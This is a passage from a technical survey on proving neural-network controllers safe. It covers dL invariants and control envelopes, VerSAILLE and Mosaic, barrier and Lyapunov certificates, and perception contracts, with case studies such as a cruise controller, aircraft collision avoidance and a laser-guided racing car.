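For a proof to apply to a real drone, the benchmark's equations would have to describe that drone. The benchmark has no wind or sensor noise, so the network receives the exact values of the variables. Other problems are less realistic. In the airplane problem, the mass, moments of inertia and gravity are all 1, and the controller sets the forces on the plane directly, so the model contains no aerodynamics. These simplifications are reasonable for testing software because they keep the mathematical difficulty, but they mean that a proof for the benchmark doesn't apply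 to any real aircraft.

The proofs would also have to cover the situations in which people use the vehicle. The unicycle starts in a square 5 cm wide, with its heading known to within 0.01 radians and its speed to within 0.01 m/s. Covering a 10 m square and every heading would take about 25 million such starting sets. JuliaReach takes seven seconds per set, so the computation would take more than five years on the competition's server and still cover only one narrow range of speeds. Larger starting sets would reduce the number needed, but only where the tool can still bound the reachable sets tightly enough.

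The behaviour of other agents is just as restricted. The leading car in the cruise control problem always brakes at the same gentle rate, while a real driver may brake four times as hard, or swerve. A proof for real driving has to cover all of these manoeuvres, which makes the reachable sets larger and the property harder to prove.

Finally, all the proofs cover only seconds of the system's operation. The longest horizon any tool completed from the full starting set is 20 seconds, for the TORA cart, whose controller makes only 20 decisions in that time.

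## Proving safety for unlimited time

A reachability tool computes sets of reachable states one control period at a time, and its guarantee ends with the last period computed. Computing more periods extends the guarantee but still leaves it finite, which is not enough for a machine that runs for hours. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, give the example of cruise control, which has to be safe however long the trip is.

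An invariant removes the time limit. Instead of following the system from set to set, one looks for a single set that the system never leaves, and makes three checks:

1. Every starting state lies in the set.
2. No unsafe state lies in the set.
3. If the system is in the set at one decision, it stays there at least until the next.

The last check covers a single control period, but it applies again at every decision, so the system stays in the set forever.

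In the loop from the section on reachable sets, the state x halves every half-second. During each control period, x moves steadily from its old value to half that value, so the interval [−1, 1] is an invariant. A short calculation for one period is enough to prove this for all time, but it has to be accurate. Plain interval arithmetic gives [−1.5, 1.5] as the next set, which is not inside [−1, 1], so it doesn't prove the invariant.

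### Differential dynamic logic

Differential dynamic logic (dL) describes a hybrid system as a program instead of an automaton. These hybrid programs have only a few building blocks.

| Program | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x := e | give x the value of e |
| x := ∗ | give x any value |
| ?Q | continue only if Q is true |
| x′ = f(x) & Q | follow the differential equation for any length of time, as long as Q stays true |
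| a ∪ b | run either a or b |
| a; b | run a, then b |
| a∗ | run a any number of times |

If a is a program and P a property, the formula [a]P means that P holds after every run of a. Safety claims take this form. The formula ⟨a⟩P means that P holds after at least one run, as in "the car can reach its goal." A run may stop following a differential equation at any moment, so [a]P covers every instant of the motion as well as the moments when the controller chooses an action.

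For the car approaching a parked lorry, let u be the commanded acceleration. The controller is the program

ctrl: u := −B ∪ (?room; u := A)

where "room" stands for a condition on d and v that is still to be found. The controller may always brake, and it may accelerate if there is room. The plant is

plant: t := 0; (d′ = −v, v′ = u, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T and v ≥ 0)

The conditions t ≤ T and v ≥ 0 do the same work as the mode invariants of the car's automaton. The safety claim is then

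v ≥ 0 and d ≥ v²/(2B) → [(ctrl; plant)∗] d ≥ 0.

In words, if the car starts where braking can still prevent a collision, then it never passes the lorry's bumper, however many decisions follow. (A car that comes to rest just touching the lorry counts as safe here, which allows ≥ instead of > throughout.)

The program ctrl is a control envelope. It defines which commands are allowed in each state, and a controller may choose any of them, so one proof about ctrl covers every controller that stays within the envelope.

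### Proving the car safe

To prove a claim about a loop, dL uses a loop invariant, a property that is true at the start, stays true after each pass through the loop, and implies safety. For the car, the invariant is d ≥ v²/(2B). The reserve r = d − v²/(2B) is the distance that would remain between the car and the lorry if the car braked now. The invariant is equivalent to r ≥ 0, and it implies safety because d is at least r.

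It remains to show that r ≥ 0 survives one control period. One could solve the equations of motion, but many plants have equations without a usable solution. dL therefore offers differential invariants, which are properties that one can prove from the derivative alone. While the car brakes, v′ = −B and

r′ = d′ − v·v′/B = −v + v = 0.

The reserve does not change, so braking is safe whenever d ≥ v²/(2B), for any length of time.

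While the car accelerates, v′ = A and

r′ = −v − v·A/B = −(A/B + 1)·v.

Every metre travelled now costs A/B + 1 metres of reserve. One metre is the distance itself, and the other A/B metres are there because a faster car takes longer to stop. In one control period the car travels at most A·T²/2 + T·v metres, so accelerating is safe when

d ≥ v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(A·T²/2 + T·v).

This is the condition "room", and it is the inequality from the first section in a different arrangement.

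With v = 10 m/s, B = 5 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, the formula gives 10 + 1.4 × 1.01 = 11.414 m. A direct calculation gives the same result. In 0.1 s of acceleration the car travels 1.01 m and reaches 10.2 m/s, and it then needs 10.2²/10 = 10.404 m to stop, for a total of 11.414 m. If the car is only 11.3 m from the lorry when it starts to accelerate, and brakes after 0.1 s, it hits the lorry at about 1 m/s.

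The proof keeps A, B and T as symbols, so it holds for every car and control period. KeYmaera X can check each step.

### From the envelope to the network

dL's proof rules suit short programs that a person can read, and a network with hundreds of neurons is not one. Teuber and colleagues therefore keep the network out of the dL proof. Their method, VerSAILLE, starts from a proved envelope and works in four steps.

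1. ModelPlex, an existing tool, turns the envelope into a formula that relates the current state to the new command. The formula is true exactly for commands that the envelope allows.
2. VerSAILLE combines this formula with the loop invariant. The resulting specification requires that in every state inside the invariant, the network's command satisfies the formula.
3. An open-loop verifier searches for a state inside the invariant where the network breaks the formula.
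4. If no such state exists, a theorem guarantees that the dL safety claim is still true when the network replaces the envelope.

For the toy car, whose network accelerates when N(d, v) > 0, the specification is

d ≥ v²/(2B) → (N(d, v) ≤ 0 or d ≥ v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(A·T²/2 + T·v)).

It contains no differential equation and no loop, because the dL proof has already dealt with both. States outside the invariant don't matter, since the car never enters them.

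Teuber and colleagues define precisely what it means for the network to replace the envelope, using a hybrid program that mirrors the network. The program assigns u an arbitrary value and then tests whether that value is the network's output, discarding every run where it is not. If the network satisfies the specification, every run of the loop with the mirror is also a run of the loop with the envelope. The loop with the envelope has no unsafe runs, so the loop with the network has none either.

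The theorem covers nearly all common activation functions. For the sigmoid, it relies on the equation s′ = s(1 − s), which Verisig also uses to turn a neuron into a flow.

A network trained on speeds up to 50 m/s may behave erratically at 80 m/s, so VerSAILLE lets the user limit every variable to a range. The proof then covers a run only while the state stays within these ranges.

### Reducing polynomials to linear queries

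Braking distance grows with the square of the speed v, so the specification contains v². If the network outputs an acceleration u instead of a yes or no, the speed after one period of length T is v + uT. The square of that speed contains the product of v and u, which are an input and an output of the network. Most network verifiers accept only linear inequalities in a fixed logical form, whereas VerSAILLE's specifications contain these nonlinear terms and nest "and", "or" and "if" freely.

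Mosaic, the other half of Teuber and colleagues' work, bridges this gap for networks made of linear pieces. It first encloses each polynomial between linear bounds. For instance, with B = 5 and speeds from 0 to 10 m/s, the stopping distance v²/10 lies between the lines v − 2.5 and v. The car can stop if d ≥ v and can't if d < v − 2.5, so only the strip in between is undecided. Splitting the speed range in half and using new lines on each half reduces the strip's maximum width from 2.5 m to 0.625 m.

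Mosaic then divides the input space into pieces that do not overlap and creates one linear query for each piece, with a list of forbidden outputs. For one aircraft specification, this produces about 19,000 queries. Multiplying out the specification's logic instead would give up to 39 trillion combinations of conditions, which is too many to check.

An ordinary verifier, nnenum, handles these queries. When it finds a counterexample, the network's on-off pattern at that point holds across a whole region in which the network follows a single linear formula. Mosaic replaces the network with this formula and uses an exact solver to check whether the region violates the original polynomial. The solver's problem has only as many unknowns as the network has inputs, typically two to four. If the region violates only the approximation, Mosaic discards it.

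For a ReLU network with bounded inputs, this procedure always ends with the right answer. This does not contradict the undecidability of reachability, because the invariant already covers the part of the problem that involves unlimited time. The running time can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

General-purpose solvers do much worse on the same task. Teuber and colleagues gave six of them the specification for a cruise controller with 256 neurons. None produced an answer within 12 hours, while their tool, N³V, took about 90 seconds.

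### Cruise control, aircraft and an airship

The cruise controller follows a car that drives at constant speed, and it may apply any acceleration that leaves enough room. N³V checked it for all distances from 0 to 100 and all relative speeds from −200 to 200. It found that about 3% of these inputs led to unsafe commands, and a simulation that started from one of the unsafe inputs ended in a crash.

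Teuber and colleagues then retrained the network, starting about 13% of the training runs inside the counterexample regions. After two rounds, counterexamples remained only in a tiny region with distances below 0.08, and N³V certified the network everywhere else in 124 seconds. The unlimited-time guarantee therefore applies to the network combined with an emergency brake that takes over in that region. The model also differs greatly from a real car, because its braking limit is 100, which would be ten times gravity in metres per second squared.

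For comparison, they gave four closed-loop tools a starting set containing 0.009% of these states. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for one control period of 0.1 seconds, and the versions of CORA, JuliaReach and POLAR available at the time proved nothing.

They also tried to use NNV to prove the invariant itself. NNV accepts only linear constraints, so they had to cut away the states closest to the invariant's curved edge. With one choice of settings, NNV then "verified" even the original network, which was known to crash, because the approximation had removed the states where the network gave unsafe commands.

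The largest case study is on vertical collision avoidance. It again uses one network per previous advisory. Each network has six layers of 45 neurons and comes from the same line of work as the VerticalCAS benchmark. Teuber and colleagues reused an envelope that Jeannin and colleagues had proved for this problem in dL. Their case study covered every height difference up to 8,000 ft, every vertical speed up to 100 ft/s, and 6 to 40 seconds until the aircraft meet, but only for intruders in level flight.

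| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
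| Strengthen climb to 2,500 | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

In one counterexample, the pilot is climbing on the system's advice when the network changes the advice to a descent. Six seconds later the aircraft enter the danger zone, although the collision was avoidable. The first counterexample for each unsafe network took between 2 and 83 minutes to find, and most of the remaining time went into listing all the others.

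The two "safe" results don't cover the advisory "clear of conflict", and a partial search with climbing or descending intruders found failures for these two networks too. Because the system switches between its networks, having two safe networks also doesn't make the whole system safe.

In the last case study, a network steers an airship around obstacles in turbulent wind. After 1.4 million training steps, it flew the airship for 30,000 time steps without a crash. N³V still found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the input space, including 72 regions with confirmed counterexamples. Training used turbulence drawn uniformly at random, which hardly ever produces the sequences of gusts that cause a crash.

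### Barrier functions

Control theorists have long proved the same kind of statement with barrier functions, without a logic for programs. A barrier function h assigns a number to each state, and the states with h ≥ 0 form the set that the system should never leave. For a plant x′ = f(x, u) with the controller u = π(x), the condition is

∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≥ −α·h(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0,

for some positive number α. The left side is the rate at which h changes along the motion. Far from the edge h may fall, but the closer it gets to zero the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all.

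The car's reserve r is a barrier function for a controller that always brakes, since r then stays constant. If the condition only requires that some allowed command satisfies it, h is a control barrier function. It then works much like a control envelope. For the car, the condition on the command u is

u ≤ B·(α·r/v − 1).

With α = 10, v = 10 and B = 5, the barrier condition lets the car accelerate at 2 m/s² once its reserve reaches 1.4 m, slightly less than the 1.414 m required in the dL proof. The barrier figure is lower because the condition assumes that the controller reacts at every instant, whereas the dL model allows for a delay of up to T. A barrier proof for continuous control therefore does not automatically cover software that updates the acceleration ten times a second.

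A valid control barrier function proves that a safe command exists in every state, but it doesn't ensure that the trained controller chooses one.

### Lyapunov functions

Invariants prove only the "avoid" part of a specification. Lyapunov functions cover the part about what the system must eventually reach. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the goal state and positive everywhere else, and it shrinks by at least a fixed fraction κ at every step:

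V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(state).

For the loop that halves x, V = |x| works with κ = ½, so x approaches zero from any starting value.

If a disturbance can raise V by at most ν per step, the system still never leaves the set V ≤ ρ as long as ρ is at least ν/κ. In the example loop, a disturbance of up to 0.1 gives ν/κ = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so a state that starts within 0.2 of zero stays within 0.2 of zero.

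These conditions hold only inside a region such as V < ρ, which can have any shape, while verifiers like alpha-beta-CROWN accept only boxes as input. Requiring V to shrink everywhere in a box usually fails, even for a good V, because states near the corners may escape. Li and colleagues instead have the verifier check, for each state in the box, that either V ≥ ρ, so the state is outside the region, or V shrinks enough and the next state is still in the box.

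### Learning a certificate and checking it

One can write h by hand for a car and a lorry, but for most nonlinear plants nobody knows a suitable function. Researchers therefore train a second neural network to be the barrier or Lyapunov function. Training usually alternates with verification, as it does for neural abstractions, but here the verifier looks for states that violate the barrier or Lyapunov condition.

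This check is harder than for most network properties because in continuous time the condition involves the gradient of h. The verifier has to bound the network's derivatives and multiply them by the plant's equations over the whole region. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) identifies this check as the main bottleneck. Exact solvers scale poorly to larger certificate networks and more state variables. Faster methods based on splitting the region had worked only for ReLU networks, whose gradient is constant on each linear piece.

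Vertovec and colleagues extend CROWN's linear bounds from a network's output to its gradient, which the chain rule expresses as a product of one matrix per layer. They bound each matrix between linear functions and combine the bounds layer by layer. Where the result is too loose, they divide the region into smaller simplices (triangles, in two dimensions). The method works for many smooth activation functions and verified larger networks than exact solvers could. For ReLU certificates, *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for validity, so a certificate that fails it is invalid.

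Another approach builds verification into training. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) computes the training loss from zonotopes that enclose the network's behaviour over whole sets of states. When the loss reaches zero, the certificate is valid and needs no separate check. The method outperformed earlier ones on most benchmarks, especially those with many variables.

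### How far certificates scale

In 2024, Teuber and colleagues knew of no comparable controller with more than 30 neurons that anyone had proved safe for unlimited time using learned certificates. In continuous time, researchers had verified only linear single-layer controllers.

By far the largest certified systems reported are monotone, meaning that raising any variable now can never lower any variable later. In a monotone traffic network, for example, adding cars to one road now never leaves fewer cars on any road later. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000 in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*. Their method also requires that raising variables in an unsafe state never makes it safe.

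Under these conditions, Alavi and colleagues prove that a system is safe if and only if it has a monotone barrier certificate. Checking a monotone certificate takes much less computation because the worst state in any box is a known corner, so testing a few corners covers all the states between them. The number of simulator runs then grows only in proportion to the number of variables, under mild assumptions about how the boxes divide the space. The method works without the plant's equations, as long as the plant is known to be monotone.

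A car with a sensible controller is not monotone. A car that is travelling at 20 m/s and obeys the first section's inequality speeds up to 21.5 m/s if the lorry is 40 m away, but brakes to 16 m/s if it is 39 m away. The car that starts in the more dangerous state therefore ends up slower. Collision avoidance depends on this kind of reversal, so the result for 13,659 variables has little bearing on learned controllers for cars and aircraft.

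Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. But the usual embedding tracks a lower and an upper bound for each variable, so, like interval arithmetic, it loses the relations between variables.

### A completeness theorem for dL

A system might be safe even if its safety cannot be proved. dL can express undecidable problems, so no set of sound proof rules can prove all of its true formulas. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Abou El Wafa and Platzer, 2026) identifies a large part of dL in which all true formulas about robust reachability can be proved.

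Their restriction is that a claim to be proved must use strict inequalities, such as d > 0, and an assumption must use weak ones, such as d ≥ 0. A true strict claim remains true when the state changes by a sufficiently small amount. The weak claim −x² ≥ x², by contrast, is true only if x is exactly zero, which no sensor could confirm. For the same reason, a controller may not test whether two real numbers are exactly equal. The restriction loses little of practical value, since the difference between d > 0 and d ≥ 0 doesn't matter to engineers.

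In this robust part of dL, every true statement that a system can reach some state has a proof that a program can find. Loops may repeat any number of times, and motion may last any length of time. Each step of the argument uses the fact that small changes don't make these statements false. When a proof needs a number, it can use a fraction. When it needs enough repetitions of a loop, one fixed number is enough for all starting states within given bounds. When it needs to follow a differential equation, small enough straight steps stay close enough to the true path to reach the target. Earlier completeness results for dL either covered a narrower class of systems or assumed an oracle for undecidable questions.

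The theorem does not cover safety for unlimited time, because it includes statements of the form [a]P only if a has no loops and its motion is bounded, and the car's safety claim has a loop. It does guarantee that if a controller can cause a crash that remains possible under small changes, dL can prove that the crash is possible. Schilling and Zimmermann's procedure for piecewise-linear loops is one-sided in the same way.

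The theorem also sets no limit on how long the search takes. The search eventually ends if the statement is true, but it may run forever if the statement is false. Abou El Wafa and Platzer leave both safety questions and an automatic version for KeYmaera X to future work.

### What an unlimited proof costs

Somebody has to find the envelope or the invariant. For the car, this took a few lines of school physics, and for the aircraft and the airship, Teuber and colleagues could build on published proofs. Software can also construct some envelopes automatically. The same envelope works for every later version of the network, so after retraining the cruise controller, Teuber and colleagues only had to run the network check again. A learned certificate avoids the search for a formula, but it usually has to be retrained and rechecked when the controller changes.

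The network must then obey the envelope everywhere inside the invariant. This is stricter than reachability analysis, which considers only states that the loop can enter from the chosen starting set. For example, a network might always brake so early that the car never comes close to the limit. It still fails the specification if it outputs "accelerate" in some state near the limit, even though the car would never reach that state. A smaller invariant can solve the problem, but it needs its own proof.

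An envelope must also account for the weakest brakes and longest delay the model allows, so it forbids some commands that would usually be harmless. Ordinary training doesn't ensure that a network stays exactly within this boundary. The larger cruise controller, six of the eight aircraft networks and the airship's pilot all crossed it somewhere. Teuber and colleagues want to try their method on more systems, but say they are limited by the shortage of networks that are safe for unlimited time.

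## Controllers that act on cameras and laser scanners

The car in the first section receives its exact distance d and speed v, and most of the controllers described so far receive a similar short list of quantities. A real car has to work out d from a camera or a laser scanner. A proof about such a car needs a model of the plant and also a model of the sensor, which specifies the readings the network may receive in each state.

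A laser scan can contain a thousand numbers, and one frame of high-definition colour video contains about six million. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) point out in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that a slight change of camera angle may change every pixel, even if the car's position can vary by only a few centimetres. Separate bounds on each pixel would have to be so wide that nothing could be proved from them, because they would allow a vast number of images that no camera could produce.

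The same state can also produce different images. The lorry 30 m away may be red or white, in sunshine or in fog. It is natural to require the network to recognise every image of a car five metres ahead, but Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) note in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* that nobody knows how to define that set of images mathematically.

Laser scanners are easier to model than cameras, because the shape of the surroundings determines most of the reading.

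### A racing car in a corridor

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) verified the steering of a tenth-scale autonomous racing car. The track is a set of corridors joined by 90-degree right turns. The car can reach 40 mph (64 km/h), but the researchers fixed the throttle to limit it to about 2.4 m/s. Every 0.1 seconds, a neural network reads the laser scan and sets the steering angle, up to 15 degrees either way. The model of the car's motion has four variables: two for position and one each for speed and heading. It ignores sideways slip, which is small at low speeds.

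The scanner sends out 1,081 rays, a quarter of a degree apart, and measures how far each ray travels before it hits something, up to 5 m. In an empty corridor, trigonometry gives every reading. If a wall is w metres away and a ray leaves at an angle φ from the perpendicular to the wall, the reading is w/cos φ.

When a ray runs almost parallel to a wall, this formula turns a small uncertainty about the car's heading into a large uncertainty about the network's input. Suppose the wall is 1 m away. A ray that points straight at it measures 1 m, and turning the car by one degree changes the reading by less than a millimetre. A ray 75 degrees away from that direction measures 3.86 m, and turning the car by one degree can raise the reading to 4.13 m.

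Near a turn, a ray may hit any of four walls, and the formula changes where the ray passes a corner. The sensor model is therefore also a hybrid system, with guards that determine which formula applies. If a ray hits one wall from some positions in the computed set and a different wall from others, the tool must follow both cases. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of rays. Ivanov and colleagues used Verisig because they could not express this model in other tools of the time.

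They trained the controllers with two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3. Both train the steering network alongside a network that predicts long-term reward, and TD3 uses two such predictors to make training more stable. The car received a reward for every step without a crash and a penalty for sharp steering outside the turns, since smooth controllers are easier to verify. Each algorithm produced three networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons and three with two layers of 128. All twelve used only 21 of the 1,081 rays.

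The specification requires the car to stay at least 30 cm from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to take the first turn and get about halfway down the next corridor. The car may start anywhere in a range 20 cm wide. Ivanov and colleagues cut this range into slices of 5 mm, and used slices of 2 mm or 1 mm if the proof failed. Verisig proved the property for ten of the twelve controllers. The average time per slice ranged from 1.1 to 6.4 hours, depending on the controller. One controller needed 100 slices and about 19 days of processor time, although many slices could run in parallel.

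Verisig verified 98 of 100 slices for a network with 64 neurons per layer and 41 rays, less than 4% of a full scan. Ivanov and colleagues stopped the runs on the other two slices after 24 hours. Verisig failed on a larger network with 41 rays, and on both network sizes with 61 rays.

The networks took up only 5 to 20% of the computing time, and the car and the scanner took up the rest. Ivanov and colleagues suggest using the structure of the track to split the proof, so that no tool has to analyze a long run all at once.

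### The same car in a real corridor

Ivanov and colleagues then tested the twelve 21-ray controllers on the real car, in a corridor with the same dimensions as the model. They first checked the scanner model with the car standing still. More than 90% of the rays that returned normally gave distances within 5 cm of the model's prediction. But shiny surfaces deflected some rays away from the scanner, and a ray that does not return looks like a ray that met no obstacle.

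Each controller therefore drove ten seven-second runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten in the unmodified corridor. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall.

| Training | Neurons per layer | Slice width in the proof | Hours per slice | Safe runs of 10, surfaces covered | Safe runs of 10, unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 64 | 2 mm | 1.1 | 9 | 0 |
| DDPG | 64 | 5 mm | 1.6 | 9 | 2 |
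| DDPG | 64 | no proof | – | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG | 128 | 2 mm | 4.7 | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG | 128 | 2 mm | 4.5 | 7 | 4 |
| DDPG | 128 | no proof | – | 9 | 0 |
| TD3 | 64 | 5 mm | 1.3 | 8 | 9 |
| TD3 | 64 | 5 mm | 2.2 | 10 | 9 |
| TD3 | 64 | 5 mm | 2.4 | 10 | 9 |
| TD3 | 128 | 5 mm | 6.4 | 9 | 9 |
| TD3 | 128 | 5 mm | 5.9 | 9 | 5 |
| TD3 | 128 | 5 mm | 3.8 | 9 | 9 |

The ten verified controllers crashed in 10 of 100 runs with the surfaces covered and in 36 of 100 runs in the unmodified corridor. One crashed in all ten of its runs in the unmodified corridor. The proofs are correct for the model, which assumes that every ray returns. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the crashes to missing rays, which still occurred occasionally after they covered the surfaces. They reproduced the effect in simulation by deleting five random rays near the turn. Four verified controllers then completed only 24%, 51%, 75%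 and 83% of their simulated runs safely.

Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour when the surfaces are covered. The runs show that the model is fairly accurate under those conditions, but not that the verified controllers were safer, because the two controllers without a proof were safe in 19 of their 20 covered runs. In the unmodified corridor, the training algorithm made a clear difference, with the TD3 controllers safe in 50 of 60 runs and the verified DDPG controllers in 14 of 40.

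Proving safety again with missing rays in the model would mean accounting for many combinations at every decision, 20,349 if exactly five of 21 rays may go missing. The proof would also fail for the controllers that crashed in simulation, because they are unsafe when rays are missing. Ivanov and colleagues tried to train a controller that tolerates missing rays, but the algorithms they used could not produce one. A missing ray can change a reading by metres, far more than the measurement noise they had added in training.

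### Assumptions that fail in end-to-end learning

In end-to-end learning, a single network maps raw sensor data to commands. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, list three assumptions of standard verification that break down for real autonomous systems:

1. The system already has a symbolic description of the world, such as the positions of all relevant obstacles, at least within some error bound.
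2. The designer knows what every agent might do in each state, including other drivers. The model may leave several actions open, but it must not omit any.
3. The designer knows the physics well enough to predict how each action changes quantities such as position and speed.

The racing car drove slowly and alone, so it largely avoided problems with other agents and with physics. The proofs about it failed in practice because the scanner did not always report the walls correctly.

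Fulton and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car approaching a stop sign. Their dL model contains a control envelope like the one for the lorry, and the envelope uses the distance to the sign. A camera supplies only pixels, so another component has to find the sign. If that component misses it, the envelope cannot ensure that the car stops.

Fulton and colleagues' system, FOSSIL, finds important objects by comparing parts of the image with stored pictures. It then uses a rule derived from a dL model to block unsafe actions, while the network continues to learn from the whole image. In the Atari game *Road Runner*, the rule keeps the player away from the car and the coyote, and the network learns by itself to collect bird seed. They acknowledge that FOSSIL does not guarantee that the image matching works. Matching is also much easier in a video game, where a coyote always looks nearly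 the same, than on a street.

They still prefer this approach to a purely statistical one. Proving a self-driving car safe by driving it would take an unrealistic number of miles, and even a slight modification would mean starting again.

*Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda based on discussions at an AI conference, describes a similar gap. A goal such as "do not harm humans" is too vague to formalise, while individual pixels mean too little to be useful in a specification. Zheng and colleagues consider end-to-end verification computationally intractable and recommend verifying perception, planning and control separately, using symbolic descriptions of objects and their relations to link them.

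### Contracts that bound the perception error

A perception contract provides such a link. It is a function M that assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of estimates that the perception system may return. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) requires two properties. Conformance means that the perception system's actual estimate lies in M(x) in every state and environment under consideration. Correctness means that the closed loop is safe whichever estimate from M(x) the controller receives each time. If both hold, the real system is safe.

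Suppose a contract limits the error in the estimated distance to the lorry to 2 m. At 20 m/s, the car needs 39.3 m to accelerate safely for another half-second. A controller that accelerates only when its estimate exceeds 41.3 m is therefore safe, and the proof doesn't involve images.

A larger M makes conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder to prove. The contract also has to cover every reachable state, and nobody knows the reachable states before the proof. Li and colleagues therefore start with a very rough over-approximation of the reachable set, which can be enough to prove a much stronger property.

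They build contracts from data, so the perception system can be a black box of any size. Their procedure samples states and environments, fits a curve to the estimates, and draws a margin around it that contains the desired share of the samples. A standard statistical result, Hoeffding's inequality, then bounds how far the true share can fall below the observed one. For a gap of at most one percentage point with 99% confidence, it requires about 23,000 samples. (Strictly, these samples should be new ones, because a contract tends to fit the data it was built from better than other data.)

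A contract of this kind doesn't give certainty. If 99% of readings conform, a controller that decides ten times a second receives a reading outside the contract about once every ten seconds, and the safety proof doesn't cover what happens then.

Li and colleagues applied contracts to an aircraft that uses a camera to land, starting 2,300 m away, and to a drone that flies through gates in a photorealistic simulator. The aircraft model has 6 variables and the drone model has 12. Both perception systems combine neural networks with other algorithms, and Li and colleagues say they are well beyond what network verifiers can handle. Their program narrows the range of environments until it can prove safety or finds an environment in which the system fails. For each vehicle, it found conditions under which it could prove safety, and for the aircraft it also found failures. A low sun was among the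 conditions that could make the system unsafe. An operator could use such results to decide when the system may fly.

Earlier work used contracts to prove that a car with camera-based lane keeping stays in its lane. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) also applies contracts in reverse, to find the states that could have produced a given reading.

### Geometric models of the camera

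Some controllers go straight from pixels to commands and never estimate a distance. Verifying one of these requires a model of the image itself.

Estornell and colleagues build the image from separate objects. In cart-pole, one piece of the picture shows the cart and another shows the pole. The state determines how far each piece moves or turns. For a range of states, their method works as follows:

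1. It computes linear lower and upper bounds on every pixel of each moving piece.
2. It combines the pieces into one picture, taking into account which piece covers which.
3. It propagates the resulting bounds through the controller with CROWN and then through the plant's equations to obtain the next set of states.

The bounds are sound for this way of drawing the scene. Estornell and colleagues tested the method on cart-pole, a pendulum and a two-link arm, with colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels, or 30,000 inputs. Bounding the largest images took 4 to 26 seconds per step. The computed sets remained useful for several steps, but tended to be looser for larger images. The team did not prove a safety specification.

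The method needs a scene that divides into a few known objects. Estornell and colleagues say this requirement suits simulators better than the real world. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) finds that work on camera-based control loops has mainly dealt with runway landing and lane tracking. Both involve markings with a simple, known shape.

### Learned models of the camera

For more complicated scenes, researchers train a network to generate an image from the plant's state. This generator and the controller together form one network with a few inputs. The taxiing aircraft example in the section on reachable sets used such a generator. A generative adversarial network (GAN) also takes random numbers as input, so its images vary for the same state.

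Cai and colleagues applied this approach to a car that must brake for a stopped vehicle. The controller sees greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels and acts 20 times a second. They divided distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells. When they analysed one control period at a time, they could not prove any cell safe, even those where the car was far away and almost stationary. In the slowest cells, the car moves at most 1.5 cm in each 0.05-second period, and each cell is 60 cm wide, but the analysis still treated the next cell as reachable at every step, as with the aircraft.

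Combining several control periods into one large network reduced this error. Cai and colleagues proved 384 cells safe with two periods and 2,669 with three. Simulations from another 3,463 cells ended in crashes, which left 3,868 undecided. When the controller made only ten decisions a second, the undecided share fell from 38.7% to 7.4%, although the car performed slightly worse.

The random numbers in a GAN have no physical meaning, so verification has to cover a wide range of them even though it is unclear which real conditions they represent. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the random numbers, so their generator produces exactly one image for each state. They also trained the generator so that the controller would respond to a generated image as it would to the real one.

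On four small benchmarks, this generator imitated the camera more accurately than a GAN, and the computed bounds on how well the system met its specification were 1.9 to 69 times narrower. For cart-pole, Geng and colleagues settled about 92% of the starting set in 800 seconds, but only for a time horizon of 0.4 seconds. Their generator cannot represent changes in weather or light because it produces only one image per state.

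*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reintroduces variation in a form that a person can interpret. Its generator for the braking problem takes the distance, the speed and the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees, as inputs. The verifier covers every height of the sun at every step. The generator has 28,591 parameters, compared with 3.86 million for the earlier colour GAN, and reproduces test images more accurately.

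To verify each cell, they first search it for a crash by simulation. If they find none, they compute reachable sets forward, splitting them where necessary, and then work backwards from the collision. The table compares their results with those of Cai and colleagues at 20 decisions a second.

| Images | Study | Cells proved safe | Cells with a crash | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
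| Greyscale, GAN | 2024 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale, GAN | 2026 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, new generator | 2026 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The greyscale problem is now completely solved. In the colour problem, Akinwande and colleagues had analysed only three of the undecided cells. They estimate that finishing the rest would bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours. Backward analysis proved 4,216 of the 4,677 safe colour cells.

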